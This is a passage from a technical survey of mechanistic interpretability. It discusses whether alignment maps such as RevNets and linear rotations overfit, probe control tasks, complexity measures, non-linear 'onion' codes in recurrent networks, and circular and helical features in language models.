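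Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older dispute about probes. A flexible probe can memorise the link between activations and labels, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. Researchers responded by measuring how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, and scoring probes on how compactly they describe the labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the dispute.

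Untrained networks offer a similar control for alignment maps. One could train the same map on a trained and an untrained network and count only the difference in IIA. This would remove much of the IIA that the map can achieve on its own, but a positive difference would still be ambiguous. Training moves the representations of inputs with different equalities further apart, which makes the equalities easier for a map to find whether or not the later layers use them.

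Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is good reason to think that a variable is stored linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity. In their language-model experiments, linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely than RevNets did. They write that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify the inclination formally. *Parasite Features*, a later paper by Sutter and colleagues, shows that linear maps can imitate a variable too, by linking unrelated features.

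### Many explanations of one small network

Even maps that only select whole neurons can support several explanations at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list many candidate explanations and test each one.

In Méloux and colleagues' main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, so the question is which gates the network uses and where. The researchers wrote down two candidate algorithms and tried every way of assigning the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 non-redundant assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

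They also tried the opposite order, which is common in research on circuits (parts of a network that can do a task without the rest). They first searched for circuits that compute XOR, then for logic gates that match each neuron's behaviour. They found 85 circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit.

The numbers grew quickly with network size. The next table gives the median number of valid explanations for networks trained on a single gate, excluding networks with none.

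| Neurons per hidden layer | Assignments with perfect IIA | Interpretations of circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit counts are too low, because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the larger circuits.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm, because two assignments of the same algorithm to different neurons count as two explanations. A researcher who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses might not care about that difference. The task is also unusually permissive because, apart from some added noise, XOR has only four inputs and so sixteen combinations of base and source, which means there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. The number of explanations fell when the networks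 had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four gates.

The problem also occurs in networks with more than two inputs. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Restricting the maps therefore doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will fit. Swapping whole neurons did identify the right algorithm in the networks trained to use And-Or or And-Or-And, but those networks had more varied inputs, and their training favoured this kind of map.

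Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since many explanations are about equally simple. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the neurons an explanation leaves out. They also discuss giving up on a unique explanation and accepting any that lets people predict and control the network.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers had a similar debate about when a physical object implements a computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if this only required some mapping between the object's physical states and the computation's states, almost anything would implement almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also respect the separate parts of the computation and the causal relations between them.

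In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because causal abstraction already includes the requirements that Chalmers added. In their account, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on the class of maps allowed, such as all linear maps or all invertible ones. If that class includes every invertible map, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

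They discuss two ways to narrow the class of allowed maps. One is to permit only maps that pick out natural properties of the system, which requires a theory of what makes a property natural. The other is to decide on independent grounds what the network's internal states represent, and reject maps that conflict with that decision. Both need a justification beyond control of the network, because an unrestricted map already gives perfect control over everything the algorithm describes.

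Geiger and colleagues include neither restriction in the definition. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense, but deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. Their example is a circuit that computes V₁ and the final answer directly from the inputs and never computes V₂. As with the two-coordinate layer discussed earlier, a non-linear map can still align this circuit with the both-equalities algorithm. But setting V₁ to "true" under this map requires changing the part of the circuit that computes the final answer so that it computes only whether the last two inputs match.

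Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the both-equalities algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation, since people usually want to know what a system will do on untested inputs, after further training, or on a loosely defined task. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. An algorithm that fits a system only through a contrived map gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on new versions of a task, such as the price question with amounts in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

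They also argue that the maps in the theorem are hard to find and that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn them. This is true for the first-argument algorithm, but RevNets could largely align the both-equalities algorithm even with untrained networks. So the difficulty of learning the maps rules out some unwanted alignments, but not the ones that look most like a real discovery.

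Emphasizing prediction works better. The both-equalities algorithm predicts correct answers on ordinary inputs, but an untrained network gets about half of them wrong, so the algorithm predicts that network's behavior poorly regardless of the IIA. This check can't distinguish between two algorithms that both solve the task, because they predict the same outputs on ordinary inputs. A stricter check tests the map on a different kind of input from those it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues did this with language models by using new names, and the RevNet map failed on an untrained model.

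## Name prediction in Pythia models

The test with new names comes from experiments on Pythia, a series of language models that range in size from 14 million parameters to 12 billion. The developers gave every model identical training data in an identical sequence. They also published copies saved during training, so researchers can compare a model that has learned a task with earlier versions that have not. Sutter and colleagues found that RevNets can align an algorithm with Pythia models that cannot do the task.

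All the interventions were at the model's middle layer, so the experiments show what happens as maps become more flexible, but not whether linear maps lose the variable in deeper layers.

### The task and the algorithm

The task is indirect object identification, or working out who receives something. One prompt begins "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar." and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues count only the first tokens of the two names as possible answers, so a model that guesses is right about half the time.

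They tested one algorithm, ABAB-ABBA, where A is the first name in the prompt and B is the second. If A is the giver, the names in the complete sentence follow the order ABAB, and the answer is B. If B is the giver, the order is ABBA and the answer is A. The algorithm's only high-level variable is whether the order is ABAB.

Suppose the base is the prompt about Juana and Kristi, which has the order ABBA. The source introduces Tom and Anna and ends with "Tom gave it to", so its order is ABAB. Copying the variable from source to base should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". A map that copied the source's answer would instead push the model towards "Anna", a name that isn't in the base prompt.

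The variable occupied half of the layer's coordinates, or 512 of 1,024 in the 410-million-parameter (410M) model. The RevNets had one to eight layers of width 64, and each map was trained for two passes through a million interventions.

### Aligning models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task. Before training, RevNets aligned the algorithm perfectly with all four. After training, they could still align it with the two small models, which couldn't do the task, but IIA was lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models stop improving late in training and that their activations end up pointing in similar directions, which makes it harder for a map to extract the information it needs.

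As with the untrained equality networks, the swapped coordinates must contain more than the variable's value. If both orders of the names are equally common, coordinates that held only the order would limit IIA to about 75%.

The 410M model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. The maps behaved differently over the course of its training:

- The eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every step, including before training.
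- The four-layer RevNet did almost as well, but its IIA dipped at step 1,000.
- The one-layer and two-layer RevNets reached perfect IIA only later in training.
- The linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues think the dip may occur because the model at step 1,000 relies mostly on how common each word is. It would then make little use of the context, leaving little information for the map to use.

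Of the four IIAs, only the linear map's shows roughly when the model learned the task. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that linear maps may also learn some of the task themselves. A less worrying explanation is that a swap occasionally corrects one of the model's errors, as it did in Alpaca.

RevNets did not always succeed on trained models. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410M model that started from different random weights. Three gave perfect alignment, one never learned the task, and one learned it but reached only a poor IIA even with a RevNet. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they trained that RevNet badly, since they could not try many training settings.

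That suspicion is plausible given how the maps trained. On the untrained 31M model, the map's error plateaued until after step 6,000 of about 7,800, then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at step 6,000 would have concluded that no alignment existed. The maps for the two smaller models also needed higher numerical precision and a higher learning rate to succeed. A low IIA from a RevNet can therefore result from a failed search, just as it can with a rotation.

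### Names the map has not seen

In the experiments so far, no sentence appeared in both the training and the evaluation data, but the same names could appear in both. Sutter and colleagues then used completely different names for the two sets and intervened at layer 12 of the 410M model:

| Model | Linear map | RevNet |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No alignment | No alignment |
| Fully trained | Reasonably high IIA | Perfect IIA |

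In the paper's detailed results, the learned map failed on new names only with the untrained model, but the main text describes this as a general failure.

A likely reason is that an untrained model has no general way to copy a name from the prompt to the output. Its weights are random, so the map has to learn separately which activations produce "Juana" and which produce "Kristi", and this doesn't help with names outside the map's training data. In a trained model, later layers can use attention to retrieve any name from the prompt, so the map only has to make them retrieve the right one.

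The test therefore separates a map that relies on abilities the model learned from one that memorises how to produce particular names. It doesn't show that the trained model itself computes the order of the names. Training might give names a regular representation from which a RevNet can work out the order, while the model only fetches the names. Testing the small trained models would be a good check, because they have learned a great deal about names without learning this task. Testing the 410M model shortly before step 3,000 would be another. Sutter and colleagues report the test only for the 410M model, before and after full training.

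The test also doesn't show which map better describes the trained model. The RevNet's higher IIA could mean that the model stores part of the variable non-linearly, or that the RevNet computes part of the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues wrote in their paper on computational explanation that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, so the first explanation would need separate evidence. Because the Pythia experiments tested only one algorithm, they can't show whether a map that works on new names would also fit a wrong algorithm.

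### Control tasks

Researchers had already faced the problem of probes learning the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe must give each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. Their control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

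The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The non-linear probes have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Non-linear, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

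With 1,000 units, the non-linear probe gains a tenth of a point on real tags and more than 21 points on random ones. The gain on real tags could easily come from memorising words. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time, but it made almost no difference here, and shrinking the hidden layer helped far more.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because they can identify individual words more easily there.

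The method assumes that a representation can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on randomly assigned tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart helps with random tags, so a high control score isn't due entirely to the probe.

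A control task also has to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on these shuffled labels.

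In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied control tasks to interventions. They used 29 linguistic tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" after "The author near the senators", and swapped activations along a single direction in Pythia models. They measured how much each swap changed the odds between the two possible next words, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no effect. As a control, they trained the same interventions to produce arbitrary outputs.

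In the 410M model, directions found by DAS had an average effect of 10.24, compared with 3.69 for directions taken from linear probes. After adjusting for the control, which can raise or lower a score, the probes led by 4.20 to 3.96. Their adjusted lead was larger in the 6.9B model, at 3.79 to 2.48. So even a single linear direction can produce arbitrary outputs if gradient descent chooses it for its effect on the output. Allowing only linear maps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

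Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use either And-Or or And-Or-And. These networks allow a similar control for whole alignment maps, which uses the wrong algorithm instead of random labels. Linear maps passed this control and RevNets failed it. However, the control requires a network whose algorithm is already known, while a control with random outputs does not.

### Measuring the complexity of a map

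Instead of testing what a probe can memorise, one can count the cost of the probe as part of its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do this by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's representations of some words, but only Alice has the correct tags. She wants to send the tags to Bob in as few bits as possible. If she also sends him a probe, the total length of the message is

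L = cost of the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag yᵢ for representation xᵢ. A tag to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a tag it is almost sure of costs almost nothing. A large probe that memorises every tag makes the second part short, but the first part long.

Alice can also avoid sending the probe by using online coding, in which she sends the tags in blocks. After each block, she and Bob separately train the same probe on all the tags sent so far, and they use it to encode the next block. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a long message.

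On ELMo's word vectors before they take in any context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the message for the random tags was longer, at 267 kilobits against 163 when Alice sent the probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten needed a longer message for them. Message length also distinguished trained from untrained models better than accuracy did. On part-of-speech tags, probes were 97.8% accurate on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% on one with random weights, while the online messages took 192 and 294 kilobits.

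One could apply the same idea to alignment maps by measuring how many interventions a map needs before it predicts new ones well. On the untrained 31M Pythia model, the map's error was still high after a full pass through a million interventions, so its message would probably be long. Showing that this measure separates untrained from trained models would require repeating it on a trained model.

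*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues against choosing a single probe. A complex enough probe can extract almost anything from a representation that preserves the sentence, so accuracy alone reveals little about the representation. Choosing probes for simplicity alone favours plainly worse representations. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes of any complexity tagged words more accurately from one-hot vectors, which give each word an arbitrary code and ignore context, than from the representations of the language model BERT.

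Pimentel and colleagues instead plot the best accuracy at each level of complexity and compare the whole curves or the areas under them. They also recommend harder tasks, because looking up each word's tag already gives 86% accuracy in English. When probes had to recover the full grammatical structure of English sentences, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.32 for one-hot vectors.

The Pythia results during training can be read as curves of this kind. Before training, only the deeper RevNets have a high IIA. After training, a one-layer RevNet reaches a perfect IIA, and a linear map comes close. As the model learns the task, the map needs less complexity to reach a high IIA, although the eight-layer RevNet's results alone show no change.

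This reading depends on how one measures complexity. A rotation is simpler than any RevNet by number of layers, but not by number of parameters. A rotation of 1,024 coordinates has about 524,000 free parameters. If F and G each have one hidden layer, a one-layer RevNet of width 64 has about 132,000, and a four-layer one has about 529,000. By this count, the rotation is about as complex as the four-layer RevNet, which can align the algorithm with an untrained model, and about four times as complex as the one-layer RevNet, which can't.

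Description length doesn't settle the matter either. To calculate the description length of a probe's weights, Alice and Bob must first agree on which weights are likely, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that one can choose these assumptions to favour a preferred probe. Online coding avoids encoding the weights directly, but its result still depends on the probe's design and training. Pimentel and colleagues call measuring complexity a very open problem.

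### Constraints from outside the score

Several recent proposals would restrict maps, or the claims based on them, without ranking maps by complexity. One takes the restrictions from a theory of the task. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper with case studies on the sounds and structure of words, argues that linguistic theory supplies constraints that experiments can refute. For example, phonologists describe "b" and "p" as differing in voicing, just as "d" and "t" do. A map that finds voicing with the first pair should also turn "d" into "t". Such constraints exist only where there is a good theory, and a network may not solve the task the way the theory describes.

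Theories of representation suggest another restriction. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The perfect maps on untrained Pythia models do badly on the third. The models choose the wrong name about half the time, yet copying the variable always has the effect that the source's true order should have. The variable is therefore never wrong and can't explain any of the models' mistakes. This check would reveal little about a model that rarely makes mistakes.

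*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* looks to causal representation learning, a field that studies when data determine the hidden variables behind them, for the missing assumptions. The field's results typically require observations under several different interventions on those variables, which is hard to arrange inside a network when the researcher is still trying to find out what the variables are. The paper also recommends limiting claims to what the evidence supports. A set of successful swaps supports a claim about their average effect on the prompts tested, but not automatically a claim about what the model would have done under an untested intervention.

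*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to make claims about average scores such as IIA statistically precise. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score should cover, then samples from them and reports a confidence interval. With n interventions, the simplest 95% interval extends √(ln 40 / (2n)) either side of the measured score, which is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 interventions. Asiaee also gives intervals that stay valid when researchers check the results repeatedly and stop once they look good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary interval.

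These guarantees apply to the score of a finished map and do not limit the map itself. They would correctly certify near-perfect IIA for an untrained Pythia model's RevNet on prompts with familiar names, but the certificate would not extend to new names.

Using new inputs as the criterion has an advantage over the other proposals because it needs neither a measure of complexity nor a theory of the task. Geiger and colleagues argue that if a map picks out states that are native to how a system works, new inputs will produce those same states, and the map will continue to predict the system's behaviour. They think this partly justifies the focus on linear maps.

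It is hard to decide how new the inputs must be. RevNets scored well on untrained equality networks even though the test objects were all new, because a rule for comparing vectors works on all vectors of the same kind. A harder test would change the kind of input, such as by using much larger numbers. But a trained network may fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on, and then a low IIA could come from either the network or the map.

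## Recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear code

Another way to restrict a map is to base its form on a hypothesis about how a particular network stores a variable. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) did this for networks trained to repeat a sequence of tokens. In the smallest networks, linear interventions failed almost completely, while an intervention based on the hypothesis worked more than 80% of the time. This is the strongest evidence so far that linear maps can miss a variable a network uses.

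Unlike the equality network after its last hidden layer, these networks still run many non-linear steps after the intervention, so they can decode a non-linear code themselves.

### The repeat task

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector, its state. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by

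hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ.

Here uₜ is a candidate vector computed from the current token and the previous state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate zₜ has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. When that number is near 1, the candidate's value replaces the old one, and when it is near 0, the old value stays.

The network reads one to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then a marker, and must output the same tokens in the same order. Each output becomes the next input. The state has to hold the whole sequence when the marker arrives, which is when the researchers intervened. Each high-level variable is the token at one position.

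### Linear interventions at six network sizes

Csordás and colleagues used a version of DAS that learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. If the base is K, D, M, C and the source is B, R, A, T, copying positions one and three from the source should make the network output B, D, A, C. An intervention counts as a success only if the whole output sequence is right. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs.

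| Entries in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task, no intervention | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear, single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude-based | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Linear swaps of single tokens work well only in networks of the two largest sizes. The second linear test assumes that the state holds pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as BD, DA and AC for the sequence B, D, A, C. Pairs suit a network that receives its own last output, because after D it can look up the pair that starts with D. At size 256, switching from tokens to pairs raises accuracy from 18% to 97%, although both maps are linear. So a linear map can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong variables.

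At sizes 48 and 64, neither choice works. To check whether DAS fails because the states are small, Csordás and colleagues trained other networks that receive only blank tokens while they repeat the sequence. Linear swaps of pairs worked 95% of the time in these networks at size 64, so DAS can find a linear code in a state that small.

### Storing two tokens in one number

The gates suggested a different explanation. In the largest network, the gates close sharply and at different times, which reserves separate entries of the state for each position. At size 64, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network decodes it one layer at a time.

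Suppose the state is a single number and there are two tokens, A (+1) and B (−1). The network stores the first token at full scale and adds the second at a scale of 0.4.

| Sequence | State | State minus first token |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B, A | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| B, B | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The sign of the state gives the first token. After producing that token, the network receives it as input and can subtract it from the state. The sign of what remains gives the second token.

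A linear probe can't read the second token from this state. From lowest to highest, the four states end in B, A, B and A, so no threshold separates the two tokens. A linear swap can only replace the whole number, which changes both tokens. But anyone who knows the current second token can change it by addition. Adding 0.4 × (−1 − 1) = −0.8 changes the second token from A to B, whether the first token is A or B.

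The same problem arises in a larger state, where each token is a vector. In a pure onion code, a token has the same direction at every position in the sequence, so any direction that carries the second token also carries the others.

The scale of 0.4 comes from a toy model that Csordás and colleagues built to illustrate the idea, and it repeated every test sequence correctly in all five training runs. They chose a ratio below one half so that the later tokens together can't outweigh the one the network has to output next. At 0.4, the ninth token has less than a thousandth of the first token's scale. The GRUs could still use onion codes with 16-bit numbers, possibly because many entries of the state hold redundant copies.

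An onion code needs only 30 directions to store thirty tokens in nine positions, whereas a linear code for single tokens would have to distinguish 270 directions in a state of 64 entries. But lack of space can't be the whole reason the networks use an onion code, since the networks without feedback solved the task at size 64 with a mostly linear code. Feedback matters because it identifies which token to subtract.

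Probe results are consistent with this account. At size 64, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the state only 1% of the time, and a non-linear probe with no feedback recovered it 4% of the time. A probe that repeatedly identifies the strongest token and subtracts it recovered the sequence 97% of the time. A general non-linear classifier can therefore miss information that the network uses.

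### An intervention built on the hypothesis

To replace the token at position j, Csordás and colleagues change the state by

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b.

Each token has one learned vector e, used at every position. The scale sⱼ depends only on the position, and g, γ, β and b each have one learned value per entry of the state. With 30 tokens, the intervention learns 34 numbers per entry, or 2,176 at size 64. A rotation of the same state has 2,016 free parameters, so the magnitude-based intervention succeeded with about as many parameters as a linear map that failed. A ten-layer RevNet of width 64, with one hidden layer in each of its functions, would have about 84,000 parameters.

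The comparison with single-token swaps is slightly unfair, because those swaps replace about half of the tokens at once while the magnitude-based intervention replaces one. The swaps of pairs also change one token at a time, and at size 64 they succeed 1% of the time, compared with 87% for the magnitude-based intervention.

The result is better evidence than a high IIA from a general RevNet, which can also align algorithms with untrained networks. One reason is that the formula only adds a vector to the state, so the network still has to do the decoding. The vector depends only on the position, the old token and the new token, so it contains no information about the rest of the sequence. An untrained network can't repeat the remaining tokens, so the intervention would almost always fail on an untrained network, except with very short sequences. Csordás and colleagues don't report testing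 this, but it follows from the formula.

The intervention also did badly when its assumptions didn't hold. Accuracy fell to 21% with γ and β fixed at 1, which prevents the intervention from learning how the scale changes with position. An intervention that did nothing would score about 3%, since the new token occasionally matches the old one. On the networks without feedback, the full intervention reached only 24% at size 48 and 41% at size 64.

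The intervention's success doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code, because the same intervention reached 94% at size 1,024, where linear maps find a separate subspace for every position. Csordás and colleagues think this happens because the gates of the large networks also close in order. The formula gives each entry of the state its own rate of decay, so it can approximate gates that close at different times. The case for an onion code in the small networks therefore also depends on the probes, the pattern of the gates and the failure of linear maps.

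The researcher also specifies which token the intervention removes, whereas an alignment map has to read that token from the state. Csordás and colleagues show how their probe could read it. The resulting map outputs one token vector per position plus a remainder, and its inverse is a weighted sum. The map has more outputs than the state has entries, and it is only approximately invertible because the probe sometimes errs. It is therefore not strictly an alignment map, but because its inverse is so simple, it can do little of the network's computation itself.

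### Beyond the repeat task

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) tests the onion hypothesis on a recurrent network trained on natural words, which are sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). Magnitude again decays with position, but the code also rotates systematically. A description with both effects was more accurate than one with magnitude alone and needed fewer parameters. The rotation gives a phoneme different directions at different positions, so linear maps might separate positions better in this network than in the repeating networks.

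It is unclear whether language models use onion codes. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn them, since transformers must represent an enormous number of features in relatively small vectors, but did not test this. An onion code lets a network retrieve tokens only in order or in reverse order. A transformer has less need for it because attention can look up any earlier token directly.

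*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions another possible obstacle, layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's vectors and might lead the model to use directions instead of magnitudes. This is a weak argument against onion codes in particular, because they depend on the relative sizes of the tokens' contributions, which don't change when the whole vector is rescaled. The onion probe itself normalises its input at every step.

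### Circles and helices inside linear subspaces

Sutter and colleagues cite the recurrent networks, along with work on days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix, as strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. But a rotation can capture a circle, and it can also capture a helix if the intervention size is large enough.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis had combined, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers linearity more important. It requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. A circle of weekdays can meet both requirements, but an onion code breaks the scaling requirement because scaling a token's vector changes the token's position in the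 sequence.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models represent weekdays and months as circles. They call these features non-linear only in the sense that the features need more than one dimension, and agree that the features lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

Suppose twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). Copying only the first coordinate from April to January gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any month. Copying both coordinates gives April. A non-linear map could instead store the month in a single coordinate, the angle.

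Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They reduced the activations to five dimensions, found the circle with a linear probe and moved the activation to the point for another day. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token. GPT-2 also has circles of weekdays but answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly, so having a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

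Linear maps would have trouble separating two variables if a plane stored one in its angle and the other in its radius, as in the earlier polar-coordinate example. Engels and colleagues found that the radius in GPT-2 varies with a feature's intensity. When they moved Mistral's activations to many points inside and outside the circle, the results indicated that the model determines the day from the angle. They did not identify a second variable that the model determines from the radius.

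Numbers have a similar structure with more dimensions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a number *a* by nine functions: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A matrix converts these nine values into activations. The sines and cosines are non-linear in *a*, but the activations all lie in a linear subspace of at most nine dimensions.

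Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this helix to three models and used the fitted values to replace the activations for one number with those for another. They measured how much each replacement raised the model's score for the correct sum. At the best layer in GPT-J, the score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the complete activations and 6.13 with the nine directions in which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The helix's form, like that of the onion intervention, comes from a hypothesis, and this control shows that the helix can fail. The helix is also incomplete, because it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on three of five other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5.

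Their proposed algorithm adds numbers by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 27 is at seven tenths. Adding these gives 1.3 turns, which ends at three tenths and matches the last digit of the sum, 63. The model needs non-linear operations to combine the angles, but a linear map can still recover the numbers and their sum. A non-linear calculation therefore doesn't imply that its variables are encoded non-linearly.

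### Calculating with months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate halfway around the circle of months, as the circles suggest it might.

Their evidence comes from linear interventions. They used DAS to find subspaces of up to eight dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to sixteen for hours and ordinary addition. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition problem made it output the sum. When the model had answered the question about months wrongly, this still produced the right sum in 63% of interventions.

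The experiment also shows a variable disappearing with depth. At the last token, IIA for the starting month was close to 100% just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Immediately afterwards it fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the resulting month rose to 100%. More than ten layers follow layer 18, so a linear readout can't explain the fall. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the model has used up the two inputs to compute their sum.

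The researchers also changed the sum by moving activations along the directions of linear probes for sines and cosines. The probes came from ordinary addition but could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, which suggests that these features alone don't fully control the answer. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition, so the model doesn't use that circle to add.

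### Moving along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day, month, letter or age to another. They moved them either in a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for each value.

Following the curve from Monday to Thursday shifts the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words become more likely than any single valid answer. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs deviated from those the model normally produces. The total deviation for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09.

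These non-linear interventions don't show that linear alignment maps miss the variables. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, and the straight and curved paths start and end at the same points. An interchange intervention that swaps the whole subspace moves the activation directly to the end of the path. The choice of path matters for steering, where a researcher may want to stop halfway.

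In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers moved a model's activations from those for a normal distribution with mean 300 towards those for one with mean 700. On the straight path, the predicted distribution was too wide when its mean reached 500. Following the curve kept the width close to the intended value.

The choice between straight and curved steering matters more when the representation curves strongly between the two endpoints. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compares the two methods for steering between the personas a language model can adopt. For some pairs of personas, the straight path passes through activations that no observed persona produces, and the model's behaviour becomes incoherent. For other pairs, the representation is almost flat and the two paths nearly coincide. The ratio of the curve's length to the straight-line distance predicts which pairs need the curved path.

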